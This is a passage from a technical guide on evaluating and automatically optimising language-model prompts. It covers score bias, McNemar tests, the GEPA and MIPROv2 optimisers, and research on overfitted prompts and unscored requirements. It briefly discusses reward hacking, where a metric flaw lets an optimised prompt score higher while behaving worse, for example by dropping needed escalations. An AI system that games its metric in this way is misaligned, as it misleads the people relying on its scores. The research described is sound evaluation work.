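Picking the highest-scoring prompt adds an upward bias to its score. If 20 candidate prompts are all exactly 80% accurate and each is scored on its own 150 cases, the best score will, by luck, average about 86%, which is about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. Optimisers usually score all their candidates on the same cases, which reduces the bias because an easy set raises every score. With a correlation of 0.5 between candidates' scores, the bias would be about 4 points instead of 6.

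A fresh test set removes this bias, and the correction can be large. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's runs on hearsay, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 cases, but on the 49 test cases the new prompt got only one more right than the old one. Across the 17 runs that produced an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test.

To compare an old prompt with a new one, the team should run both on the same cases and look only at the cases whose outcome changed. Say the new prompt repairs 12 and breaks five, a gain of seven cases in 150, or 4.7 points. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 17 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

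$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{17}{k} \frac{1}{2^{17}} = \frac{2 \times 9402}{131072} \approx 0.14.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least as large as 12 repairs against 5 new failures in 150 cases would arise by chance about one time in seven, even though most teams would be pleased with such a gain. With twice the cases and the same proportions (24 repairs and 10 new failures in 300), p falls to about 0.02.

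Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per prompt to detect a five-point difference in pass rate four times in five. That is enough when pass rates are 90% or slightly higher. At 80%, each prompt needs about 900 cases if the two are tested on separate sets. If both prompts run on the same cases and about 11% of outcomes differ between them, as in the example, about 350 cases are enough.

None of this helps much with rare harms. Suppose the assistant produces no harmful output in 300 test cases. If its true rate of harmful output were $r$, the chance of this result would be $(1-r)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $r$ is 1%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 2,000 messages a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 harmful outputs a day. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the shop would need about 3,000 test cases with no harmful output.

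### New failures behind an unchanged average

Net regression is the number of cases a change newly breaks, minus the number it newly repairs, as a share of all cases. Han and Kim (2026) apply it to each unscored requirement in a preregistered study, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* For the change above, it is (5 − 12) / 150, or −4.7 points, which is negative because the change repaired more cases than it broke. Applied to accuracy, net regression is the change in accuracy with the sign reversed, so it hides as much as the average does. The team therefore needs it for each requirement separately, along with the numbers of newly broken and newly repaired cases.

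*Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) gives a formula that shows how the counts combine. If $a$ is the old accuracy, $r$ the share of old errors repaired and $d$ the share of old successes broken, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = (1-a)\,r - a\,d.$$

The shop's new prompt repaired 12 of 30 errors (40%) and broke five of 120 successes (4.2%), which gives the 4.7-point gain. At the same two rates, a prompt that starts at 95% would gain 2 points from repairs and lose 4 to new failures, a net loss of about 2 points. A rewrite can do more harm to a prompt that already works well because there are more successes to break.

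*RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) reports on a program that answered questions about contracts and then audited its own answers. Over 800 runs, the first version of the audit barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.25% to 80.12%, because it repaired 20.9% of the wrong answers (about 33) but broke 5.3% of the right ones (about 34). After a revision aimed at those new failures, the audit broke only 0.9% of the right answers and accuracy reached 81.38%. Prompt optimisation also produces gains and losses that partly cancel out. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Mitra and Mahmud found that 54 of 393 outcomes changed for a net gain of eight.

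Some of these changes are noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another day. Running the old prompt twice shows how many outcomes change for this reason. When Mitra and Mahmud did this on 42 cases, one outcome flipped.

Even simple, sensible-looking prompt edits can fix one task and break another. Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases per task and one run per case. The table shows how many cases three of the versions passed.

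| Model and prompt | Extracting data as JSON | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, basic prompt | 4 | 26 |
| Qwen 2.5, generic rules added | 22 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5, full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 |
| Llama 3, basic prompt | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3, generic rules added | 2 | 22 |
| Llama 3, full "improved" system prompt | 28 | 16 |

The generic rules greatly improved Qwen's JSON but made its cited answers much worse, while Llama's cited answers improved slightly. With only thirty cases, a difference of three means little, but a fall from 26 to 9 is far too large to be luck. The extraction gains are overstated because the basic prompt often failed only by wrapping good JSON in other text. The citation check is also crude, as it looks for citation marks and expected words without testing whether the source supports the claim. Commey wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks,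 so the exact numbers won't apply to another program. A team would still be unwise to add general tips to a prompt without testing every task it is used for.

### Comparing models fairly

The same problem affects the choice of model. A team that tries five models with one prompt is partly measuring how well each one suits that prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues, from SAP and Stanford, tested five anonymised models from 2024 on eight datasets, three public and five from SAP's business tasks. They ranked the models using a shared prompt, then optimised the prompt for each model separately and ranked the models again.

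They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a reversal. Tau averaged 0.23 when they optimised only the instructions, and 0.36 on the three public datasets when they optimised worked examples too. On the school maths problems, Model B scored highest with the shared prompt, at 85.0%. With optimised instructions, Model D rose from 81.3% to 93.0% and ranked first.

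These figures probably overstate the reshuffling. The five models began within 4.3 points of each other on 300 maths problems, where the standard error is about 2 points, so their original order was partly due to chance. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation once, and one of the business tasks had only 56 cases. They tested on all 56, including those the optimiser had learned from. Some of Model D's rise may also come from the scoring fault in the Tom's trees example, where the answer affected was Model D's. It is still worth optimising the prompt for each serious contender before choosing between them, and checking that the winner's lead exceeds the noise.

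### From a score to a repair

Even with a sound score, people may not know what to fix. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?", and got no answer from the developers. Groundedness means that the source documents support the model's answer. Only three of the 19 were using model judges, so better judges alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

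The interviews point to two causes. Feedback such as "patronising" describes a whole response and doesn't show which part of the program caused the problem. Even a precise score may not show whether the fault lies in the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model or its settings. One team found it easier to start again than to find the fault.

van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding in advance, for each component, how it is most likely to fail, how the team will notice and what it can then change. They also advise changing one thing at a time and keeping a record of each result. They drew this advice from teams that seemed to cope better and from earlier research, and didn't test it. Their sample came through professional networks, social media and conferences, and may lean towards people who already take evaluation seriously.

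For the refund assistant, the advice means scoring the two modules separately. If the first call looked up the wrong order, the decision prompt needs no editing. If it looked up the right order but the decision was wrong, the log should record which rules the second call received, because the fault may be an out-of-date row in the table.

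## Searching for better prompts automatically

If the log shows that the refund assistant found the right order, received the right rules and still made the wrong decision, the fault is probably in the decision prompt. A member of staff can edit the prompt, rerun the tests and see whether the score goes up. A prompt optimiser does this repeatedly, using a language model to make the edits.

Nearly all prompt optimisers repeatedly propose a prompt, run it on some cases, score the results and select which prompts to keep. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. It runs the current prompt on the training cases, then sends the prompt and the failed cases to a model and asks for better prompts. It scores these on the validation set, keeps the best and starts again, for at most three rounds. The model that does the task is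 called the task model, and the one that reads its failures and rewrites its prompt is called the reflection model. The same model can do both jobs.

### From APE to TextGrad

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), one of the earliest of these optimisers, shows a model a few solved cases and has it write an instruction that would produce those answers. It repeats this many times and keeps the highest-scoring instruction. OPRO also shows the model its earlier prompts and their scores, then has it write a better one. Neither method shows the model why a prompt did badly.

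ProTeGi adds an explanation of the prompt's failures. A model criticises the prompt on the cases it got wrong, a further call edits the prompt to address the criticism, and the search carries several of the best versions forward. The criticism is called a "gradient", after the numerical gradient that a training algorithm uses to adjust each weight in a neural network. TextGrad extended the idea to programs with several modules by passing criticism of the final answer back to the modules that contributed to it.

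Another approach trains the model that writes the prompts. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* does this with reinforcement learning. The method raised the answer score by 10.98 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several documents, but did little for school maths. The training does not always add much. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) removed it from a similar optimiser called StablePrompt. Accuracy on classification tasks stayed within half a point of the trained version's, at about a third of the cost, but the trained version scored 1.8 points higher on a broad set of exam questions.

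### MIPROv2: choosing among combinations

MIPROv2, part of the DSPy framework, searches for instructions and worked examples together. Zhou and Cheng (2026) outline its three stages in *Explore More, Validate Less*.

1. It bootstraps examples, which means taking them from high-scoring training runs, as DSPy's basic compiler does. Each good run supplies an example for every module, including the ones in the middle, for which nobody has written correct answers.
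2. It proposes instructions. A model receives a description of the program, information about the task and some of the examples, and writes several candidate instructions for each module.
3. It searches the combinations, using validation scores.

The third stage needs an efficient search method because there are so many combinations. With ten instructions and ten sets of examples for each of the refund assistant's two modules, there are 100 options per module and 10,000 combinations for the whole program. Running every combination on 150 validation cases would take 1.5 million rollouts.

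MIPROv2 therefore uses a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that estimates which untried combinations are likely to score well. Suppose MIPROv2 has tried 20 combinations and splits them into the best five and the other 15. Instruction 3 for the decision module appears in three of the best five (60%) and in one of the other 15 (about 7%). The ratio is about 9, so the next trial will probably include instruction 3. The real calculation applies the same principle to the choices jointly. Each trial uses only a small batch of cases, and the optimiser periodically runs the most promising combination on the full validation set.

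MIPROv2's weakness is that it writes all its instructions before the search starts. The surrogate can find a good combination of them, but it can't add a sentence about a failure that appears during the search.

### GEPA, step by step

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) writes new instructions throughout the search. It keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a complete set of prompts for the program. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues published, one round goes like this:

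1. Choose a parent from the pool. At first the pool holds only the original prompts.
2. Run the parent on a small random batch of training cases, called a minibatch. Record the trace, which includes each module's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
3. Collect feedback. As well as a number, the metric returns any text that explains the score, such as an error message or a clerk's note.
4. Pick one module, taking the modules in turn. The reflection model receives that module's prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt for it.
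5. Run the changed program on the same minibatch. If the score hasn't improved, discard the change.
6. If it has, add the new candidate to the pool and score it on every validation case.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. An optional step called Merge combines two candidates by taking one module's prompt from each.

In the refund assistant, a minibatch might include a customer who returned a toaster late because someone on the shop's chat line had given the wrong deadline. The assistant refused the refund, and the clerk's feedback reads: "Should have escalated. Customer reports wrong advice from us, and we need to check the chat log." The reflection model can use this note, which contains far more information than a score of 0, to write a new step in which the assistant looks for reported advice before applying the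 deadline.

### Choosing the next parent

The obvious parent is the candidate with the best average, but a search that always starts there can get stuck improving one idea. GEPA looks at individual cases instead. Suppose there are three candidates and four validation cases:

| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
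| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

GEPA first lists the top scorers on each case: A and C on case 1, A on case 2, B on case 3, and all three on case 4, where they tie at zero. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. Nothing dominates B, because B alone solves case 3. The remaining candidates, A and B, form the Pareto frontier.

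GEPA then draws a parent at random, with odds that depend on how many cases each candidate leads. A leads on cases 1, 2 and 4, and B on cases 3 and 4, so

$$P(A) = \frac{3}{3+2} = \frac{3}{5}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{2}{5}.$$

A greedy search would take A every time and never build on whatever lets B solve case 3.

Case 4 does not show which candidate is better, yet it moves the odds from 2/3 and 1/3 to 3/5 and 2/5. Cases that every candidate passes, or every candidate fails, push the odds towards equal. If most of the validation set consists of such cases, the choice of parent is nearly uniform.

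Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on four tasks, using the open model Qwen3 8B and keeping the rest of GEPA fixed. The Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

### GEPA's published results

The full comparison covers six tasks: HotpotQA, checking claims against documents (HoVer), following precise instructions (IFBench), keeping private details out of requests to an outside model (PUPA), and two sets of maths problems. Agrawal and colleagues ran it on Qwen3 8B and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. On Qwen they also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. These are the average scores:

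| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not run |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not run | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with Merge | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average. It led by 19 points on HotpotQA but trailed on the AIME-2025 maths problems, 32 to 38.

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, with an average of 3,936, about a sixth as many. The better-known figure of "up to 35 times" fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full run used 3,593 rollouts, and nobody could have known at rollout 678 that the remaining ones would not produce a better prompt.

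GEPA outscored MIPROv2 by an average of 7.0 points on Qwen and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 mini. The margin of "over 10%" given in the paper's abstract is true only of some individual tasks.

Chen later ran the same six tasks on the same two models and got similar gains for GEPA, about 11 points on each, but its lead over MIPROv2 shrank to between 4 and 5 points. Zhou and Cheng found less consistent gains using Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks. GEPA beat the unoptimised prompt in only five of ten comparisons, and MIPROv2 did so in six. GEPA gained 9 to 10 points on HotpotQA, but its average gain on the other four tasks was about zero. Zhou and Cheng gave credit on HotpotQA only for exact matches, so some of that gain may come from wording answers to match the reference answers.

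### A much simpler search comes close

Chen mainly wanted to find out how much of this machinery matters. The control method gives a model a few randomly chosen solved cases, has it write a prompt, scores that prompt on 15 to 50 validation cases and keeps the best one so far. It doesn't use failures, so it is essentially the same as APE.

On GPT-4.1 mini, the simple method tied with GEPA at an average of 61.1. It used 1,761 rollouts and cost $7.70 per task, compared with 3,936 rollouts and $11.34 for GEPA. On Qwen3 8B, it scored 0.4 points lower than GEPA. The simple method did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. GEPA did better on HotpotQA, by 6 points with GPT-4.1 mini, and on one of the maths sets with both models.

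The tie slightly overstates how well the simple method did. Chen gave it a much larger budget on HoVer after a small run did badly, and using the small run's score would have lowered its average on GPT-4.1 mini by 1.5 points. Most of the results also come from single runs. Even so, a team with a task like the refund assistant, which has short inputs and a strict output format, should try the simple search first. GEPA's traces should be more useful when an early error in a long program causes a failure at the end, although Chen's comparison doesn't show that the traces caused GEPA's lead on HotpotQA.

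The simple method also produced shorter prompts. On PUPA, its prompts were 270 tokens long, compared with 1,180 for GEPA's. GEPA's prompts included exceptions drawn from particular training cases, and these exceptions didn't apply to the test cases. GEPA scored 90.1, while the simple method scored 94.1.

### What the reflection model should see

If the optimiser does use reflection, someone has to decide which cases the reflection model reads. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine policies in a search modelled on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B was both task model and reflection model, and each policy had 20 rounds on each of five tasks. Some of the average gains on the test set were:

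| Policy | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Only failures | 8.0 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 |
| A random mix | 3.6 |
| No cases, but each new prompt must pass a small test | 4.5 |
| No cases and no small test | 1.4 |

The top two figures are large mainly because of one set of maths problems, where showing only failures raised the score from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four tasks, showing only failures gained 1.5 points on average, and the balanced mix gained about 2.3. Showing only failures is a sensible default, but the study doesn't establish which policy is best for any particular task.

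The small test seems to matter more reliably. In the last two rows, the reflection model sees only the task description and the current prompt. Running each new prompt on three cases and requiring it to beat its parent improved the average by 3.1 points. Letting a model judge choose among the new prompts did worse on average than scoring them all, at 2.2 points against 3.6.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all eight policies that changed the original prompt raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

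### How much validation to pay for

Validation takes most of the rollout budget. With 150 validation cases and minibatches of three, GEPA would use six rollouts on a change it discards and 156 on one it accepts. A budget of 3,000 rollouts would allow the shop at most 18 accepted candidates.

In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng delay full validation. Their method first builds a pool of 100 prompts, adding each new prompt if it beats its parent on three training cases. It then runs 20 of them on the full validation set. GEPA had 30 full validations. The new method beat GEPA's average by 2.1 points on Qwen and 0.7 on Llama when it picked the 20 at random. Zhou and Cheng also tested a small neural network that predicted which prompts were good. It did better than random picking in five of ten comparisons and worse in the other five, so a team can leave it out.

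This reduces validation but not necessarily total work, because building the pool also takes rollouts. When both methods ran 20 full validations, the new method was faster than GEPA in eight of ten comparisons. GEPA's times ranged from about 45 minutes to seven and a half hours.

Saving money by shrinking the validation set is riskier. Chen's simple search scored 96.7% on a small set of IFBench validation cases but 51.5% on the test. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but a prompt can also more easily score highest by luck on a small set. On one maths task, more rollouts raised the validation score and lowered the test score. The choice of cases also matters. When Chen used the first 15 problems in a list of 45 for validation, the chosen prompt scored 46.0% on the test, compared with 55.3% when 15 problems were drawn at random.

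### Why the scores go up

An optimiser sometimes raises scores by identifying the cause of failures and adding the lesson to the prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that scores can also rise for other reasons.

Melcer and colleagues trained prompts on wrong answers, which should produce bad prompts if criticism works like a gradient. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. For the science questions, they moved each correct answer one option along. Accuracy was not significantly lower than after training on the correct answers for any of the three datasets. The experiments could have missed a small loss, but probably not a large one.

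Their explanation is that optimisation mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning in steps or keeping the answer short enough to finish. It rarely teaches anything specific to one question, so wrong answers do little damage. In line with this, asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any cases raised accuracy on two of the three datasets. This takes almost no effort, so it is a good first attempt.

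One prompt did well because it included a false rule that the logic puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This rule was the most important part of the prompt. "Unknown" is occasionally the right answer, but the model gave it far too often. In one puzzle, it answered "unknown" when asked whether each of three people was telling the truth, though only one of the three cases was impossible to settle. A model acting as critic rightly marked this down but wrongly claimed that all three had definite answers, and the optimiser turned this criticism into the rule.

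The same could happen to the refund assistant. Suppose 5% of cases need escalation, and the assistant escalates all of them plus another 15% that it should have decided itself. The optimiser tries a prompt with the rule "never escalate", and the assistant decides 80% of the needlessly escalated cases correctly. Plain accuracy gains 12 points from those cases and loses 5 from the cases that needed a person, so it rises by 7 points and the optimiser keeps the rule. Under the cost-based metric from earlier, which gives 0.9 for a needless escalation, the two groups together contributed 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.185 before the change and 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 after it. The score falls by 6.5 points, so the optimiser rejects the rule.

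Melcer and colleagues also looked at why testing new prompts before accepting them helps. On the logic puzzles, testing one new prompt per round was no better than accepting every change, but testing five and taking the best was significantly better. The benefit there seems to have come mainly from more chances to find a good prompt, and less from blocking bad ones.

Whether an edit helps can depend on the task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected nearly 20,000 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, and drew their main results from 2,095 of them, all from MIPROv2. They adjusted for features of the earlier prompt, such as its length, and looked for kinds of edit that went with gains or losses. Four links survived their correction for running many tests:

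- Adding phrases such as "make sure to" went with a loss of 10.3 points on maths.
- Adding "be concise" and the like went with a loss of 8.3 points on logic.
- Asking the model to monitor its own reasoning went with a gain of 6.2 points on tasks done in sequence, such as joining the last letters of words.
- Adding redundant or irrelevant material went with a loss of 6.0 points on the same sequential tasks.

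These phrases are a poor basis for a style guide. An optimiser may add "make sure to" because the prompt is already failing, a possibility Gong and Wen couldn't fully rule out. Most of the maths result comes from one dataset. The last link also looks uncertain, because longer prompts were associated with gains on the same sequential tasks. A phrase that helped one program should probably be tested again in another.

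### When a run is worth its cost

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisation methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, running each combination three times. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below a plain prompt with no examples. On one task, however, all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. This suggests that a team should think more about whether optimisation can help its task than about which optimiser to use.

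Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, offer a useful way to do that. They divide the possible causes of failure into three:

- The model lacks the knowledge or ability.
- Something physically limits it, such as a cap on the length of its output.
- It misunderstands the format or the instructions.

A better prompt can fix only the last of these. When Yang and Li capped answers at 150 tokens, scores stayed at the bottom of the scale with every optimiser they tried. On hard science questions, the reflection model wrote plausible rules of chemistry and physics, but these made no difference.

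Yang and Li also found almost no gains on three business tasks with qwen3.8-flash, a recent reasoning model. The tests were small, usually with 20 test cases and a search budget of eight, so they could easily have missed real gains. On a financial task, GEPA raised gpt-6's score from 0.70 to 0.89, although Yang and Li give the gain as 0.14, which doesn't match those scores. They attribute part of the gain to the optimiser working out the marking scheme. Most of the other evidence on optimisers comes from small or older models, which have more weaknesses that a better prompt can fix, so teams using the newest models should expect smaller gains.

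The shop can apply the same test by reading 50 wrong decisions and sorting them by cause. If 30 of them come from an out-of-date row in the rules table, someone should correct the row, because the optimiser can do little to fix those errors. An optimiser run is worth trying if 30 come from the assistant applying the right rule to the wrong reason for return.

The model calls are cheap. Chen's GEPA runs cost about $11 per task on a small model, and might cost a few hundred dollars on a larger one. At 2,000 messages a day and £30 per wrong decision, one extra percentage point of accuracy saves the shop £600 a day. People's time is the larger expense. The clerks need 30 hours to label 100 training cases, 150 validation cases and 350 test cases at three minutes each, unless the shop can reuse decisions it already trusts. After the search, someone also has to read the winning prompt.

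Before starting, the shop needs a metric that reflects its costs and, if it uses GEPA, written reasons for at least the failures. It should keep the original prompt among the candidates, because a search can end with a worse one. On the financial task, three runs of Yang and Li's own rule-based search ended with scores of about 0.13, while the unoptimised prompt scored 0.67.

The shop should also decide which parts of the prompt the optimiser may not change. A reflection model that reads dozens of cases decided under a 30-day limit may well write "30 days" into the procedure, where it will stay after the limit changes. Code can reject any candidate prompt that lacks the "{rules}" placeholder or states a number of days.

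## How an optimised prompt can score higher and behave worse

Suppose the shop runs GEPA and gets a decision prompt that scores four points higher than the old one on the validation set. The new prompt could still be worse to use. Its extra rules may fit only the training cases, or it may break requirements that the metric doesn't score. It may also have scored higher because a flaw in the metric rewards behaviour the shop doesn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. These faults have different signs and need different remedies.

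### Rules that fit only the training cases

A prompt overfits when it picks up details of the training cases that don't help with new ones. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from a search for a prompt that detects hate speech in online comments. When the search scored prompts only on accuracy, it produced a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics and asked about "intent to cause harm or marginalize". This prompt got 8.7% of training cases and 14.1% of test cases wrong. Madras and colleagues then added a penalty for prompts to which a language model assigned low probability, given a short description of the task. That search produced "Is this hate speech?", which got 13.1% of training cases and 11.2% of test cases wrong. The longer prompt did better in training but worse on the test, which is the usual sign of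 overfitting, though the test difference is small and comes from one dataset.

Optimised prompts tend to grow, partly because people tell optimisers to add to them. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instructs its optimiser to build prompts cumulatively, with each round adding or refining strategies for particular kinds of failure. It also forbids the optimiser to copy test cases or their answers into the prompt, which rules out plain memorising but still allows a rule that only one case will ever need.

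A prompt can keep growing long after the added text stops helping. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), prompts for HotpotQA made their largest gain early, then kept getting longer while the score stayed roughly level. In *SAGE* (2026), an optimiser's prompt for labelling figures in financial text reached about 12,000 tokens, mostly rules for telling similar labels apart, and did poorly on the test set. Prompts from two simpler methods levelled off near 3,000 tokens. On a different task, the same optimiser wrote the shortest prompts because its diagnosis of the failures pointed to a specific fix.

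### TextReg: long prompts and narrow rules

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, treat length and narrowness as separate problems that make each other worse. For a task that involves counting objects, "list each item before giving the total" is a broad rule, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" is a narrow one. Let $s(r)$ be the relevance of rule $r$ to a typical input, from 0 to 1, and let $\bar{s}(p)$ be the average over all the rules in prompt $p$. Fu and colleagues define the prompt's inefficiency as

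$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \cdot \big(1 - \bar{s}(p)\big),$$

where $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is its length in tokens. Say the refund prompt has five rules with an average relevance of 0.7 and takes 200 tokens. Its inefficiency is 200 × 0.3 = 60. An optimiser then adds five rules about leaking kettles, wedding lists and the like, each 40 tokens long and relevant to 2% of messages. The length doubles and the average relevance falls to 0.36, so the inefficiency rises to 400 × 0.64 = 256.

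Nobody can measure relevance directly, so TextReg never calculates this number. It adds three stages to an optimiser like TextGrad:

1. Before a rewrite, a model sorts each criticism of the prompt into a general rule, a patch for one case or a point of style. It passes on only the general rules. A running list of earlier rules helps, because a lesson that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
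2. After the rewrite, code checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, a model writes advice on what to merge, shorten or generalise.
3. The next rewrite follows both the criticism and the advice. If they conflict, correcting the task comes first.

To test this on unfamiliar inputs, Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. Averaged over four small models and four sets of puzzles, the results were:

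| Method | Accuracy on the larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| Plain "think step by step" prompt | 53.3% |
| TextGrad | 53.3% |
| TextGrad with a penalty for length | 55.5% |
| TextGrad with about as many model calls as TextReg | 57.9% |
| TextReg | 60.2% |

TextGrad raised accuracy on one type of three-object puzzle from 84.5% to 89.8% and on the other from 91.0% to 92.2%, but it did no better than the plain prompt on the larger puzzles. Its prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351. TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad on the three-object puzzles.

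About two thirds of TextReg's lead over TextGrad disappears when TextGrad gets a similar number of model calls. The lead was also only one to two points on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. TextReg seems to help, but a team using a strong recent model shouldn't expect a seven-point gain. Penalising length alone helped less, which supports the idea that narrow rules do harm beyond making the prompt longer.

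The shop must keep some narrow rules, such as one about a safety recall for a single toaster, even though it may concern only 1% of messages. Rules like this belong in the table that supplies "{rules}", where staff maintain them, so there is little to gain from an optimiser writing its own. For the rest of the prompt, the shop can test candidates on cases from later months and choose the shortest one whose score differs from the best by no more than noise.

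### What happened to requirements nobody scored

The refund prompt also contains requirements that the metric may not score, such as citing the rule behind a decision. In a preregistered study of October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether optimisers break such requirements. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, and did all the marking with code.

Han and Kim tested the optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable) and IFEval (following precise instructions). They ran each optimiser three times on each task, for a total of 27 runs, and then made 27 more with a safeguard added. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts.

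On the two question-answering tasks, the optimisers tried to raise exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. The starting prompt also told the model to do several things that this metric ignores:

- return one JSON object and nothing else
- cite only paragraphs that appear in the input (HotpotQA only)
- answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the answer
- keep the answer to 20 words.

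All runs on these two tasks had an output limit of 200 tokens. Han and Kim later retested the HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024. In the results below, a positive net regression means that the new prompt broke more citations than it repaired.

| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit of 200 tokens** | | | | |
| Exact match | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
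| Net regression in citations, in points | n/a | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Outputs with no usable JSON | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| **Limit of 1,024 tokens** | | | | |
| Exact match | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net regression in citations, in points | n/a | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Outputs with no usable JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With outputs limited to 200 tokens, the optimisers raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points, but most of the new citation violations came from truncated outputs. Han and Kim suspected a single cause because violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together across runs. They found that the new prompts led the model to reason in prose before writing its JSON, so many outputs reached the limit before the JSON began. The marking code counted an output without JSON as a violation of every rule that applied to its content, which accounts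 for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. Every output without usable JSON was exactly 200 tokens long.

With the higher limit, the missing answers appeared and exact match rose further. MIPROv2 went from the lowest score of the three optimisers to the highest. Net regression on citations, abstention and length was at most half a point for any optimiser.

The remaining fault was prose before the JSON, which appeared in 26% to 62% of outputs, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. Software that expects only JSON would reject all of these outputs. Most outputs under the starting prompt also broke the JSON-only rule, but mostly by putting code-formatting marks around the JSON, which software can easily strip.

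A reviewer could have missed all this by checking only that the requirements were still in the prompt. The key phrase of each requirement survived in 61 of 63 cases. (Han and Kim checked this with a simple text search, which wouldn't notice a new sentence that contradicted the old one.)

Optimisation did little damage on the other two tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to at least 72%, and the model got slightly better at declining unanswerable questions. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimisation barely changed the score.

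The study therefore shows that optimisers can raise the metric while changing the form of an answer in a way that the rest of the program can't handle. It doesn't show that optimisers generally make programs worse at meeting unscored requirements. Han and Kim thought of the truncation explanation only after seeing the results, but the retest with a higher limit strongly supports it. The study used one task model and small searches, with at most ten distinct prompts per run, and it could have missed regressions smaller than about 15 points.

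### Why two simple gates failed

Han and Kim also tried two automatic safeguards, or gates. One checked the finished candidates and accepted a prompt only if its net regression was zero or less on every requirement. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 optimised candidates and kept the starting prompt every time, losing the whole gain in accuracy. The truncated outputs counted against every candidate. The rule also made no allowance for noise, so a single changed answer among the 150 to 200 validation cases could make a prompt fail. In three runs, the starting prompt failed when the gate compared it with an earlier run of the same prompt.

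The other gate ran during the search. It gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and reported which requirement to the optimiser. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA outputs that were strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but exact match fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, exact match fell by 14 points. The target was to cut new violations by half, but most kinds fell by less than that.

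MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. Han and Kim didn't establish why. The scoring probably contributed, since the starting prompt broke the JSON rule in more than 90% of cases and began the search with a score of 5.5% or less.

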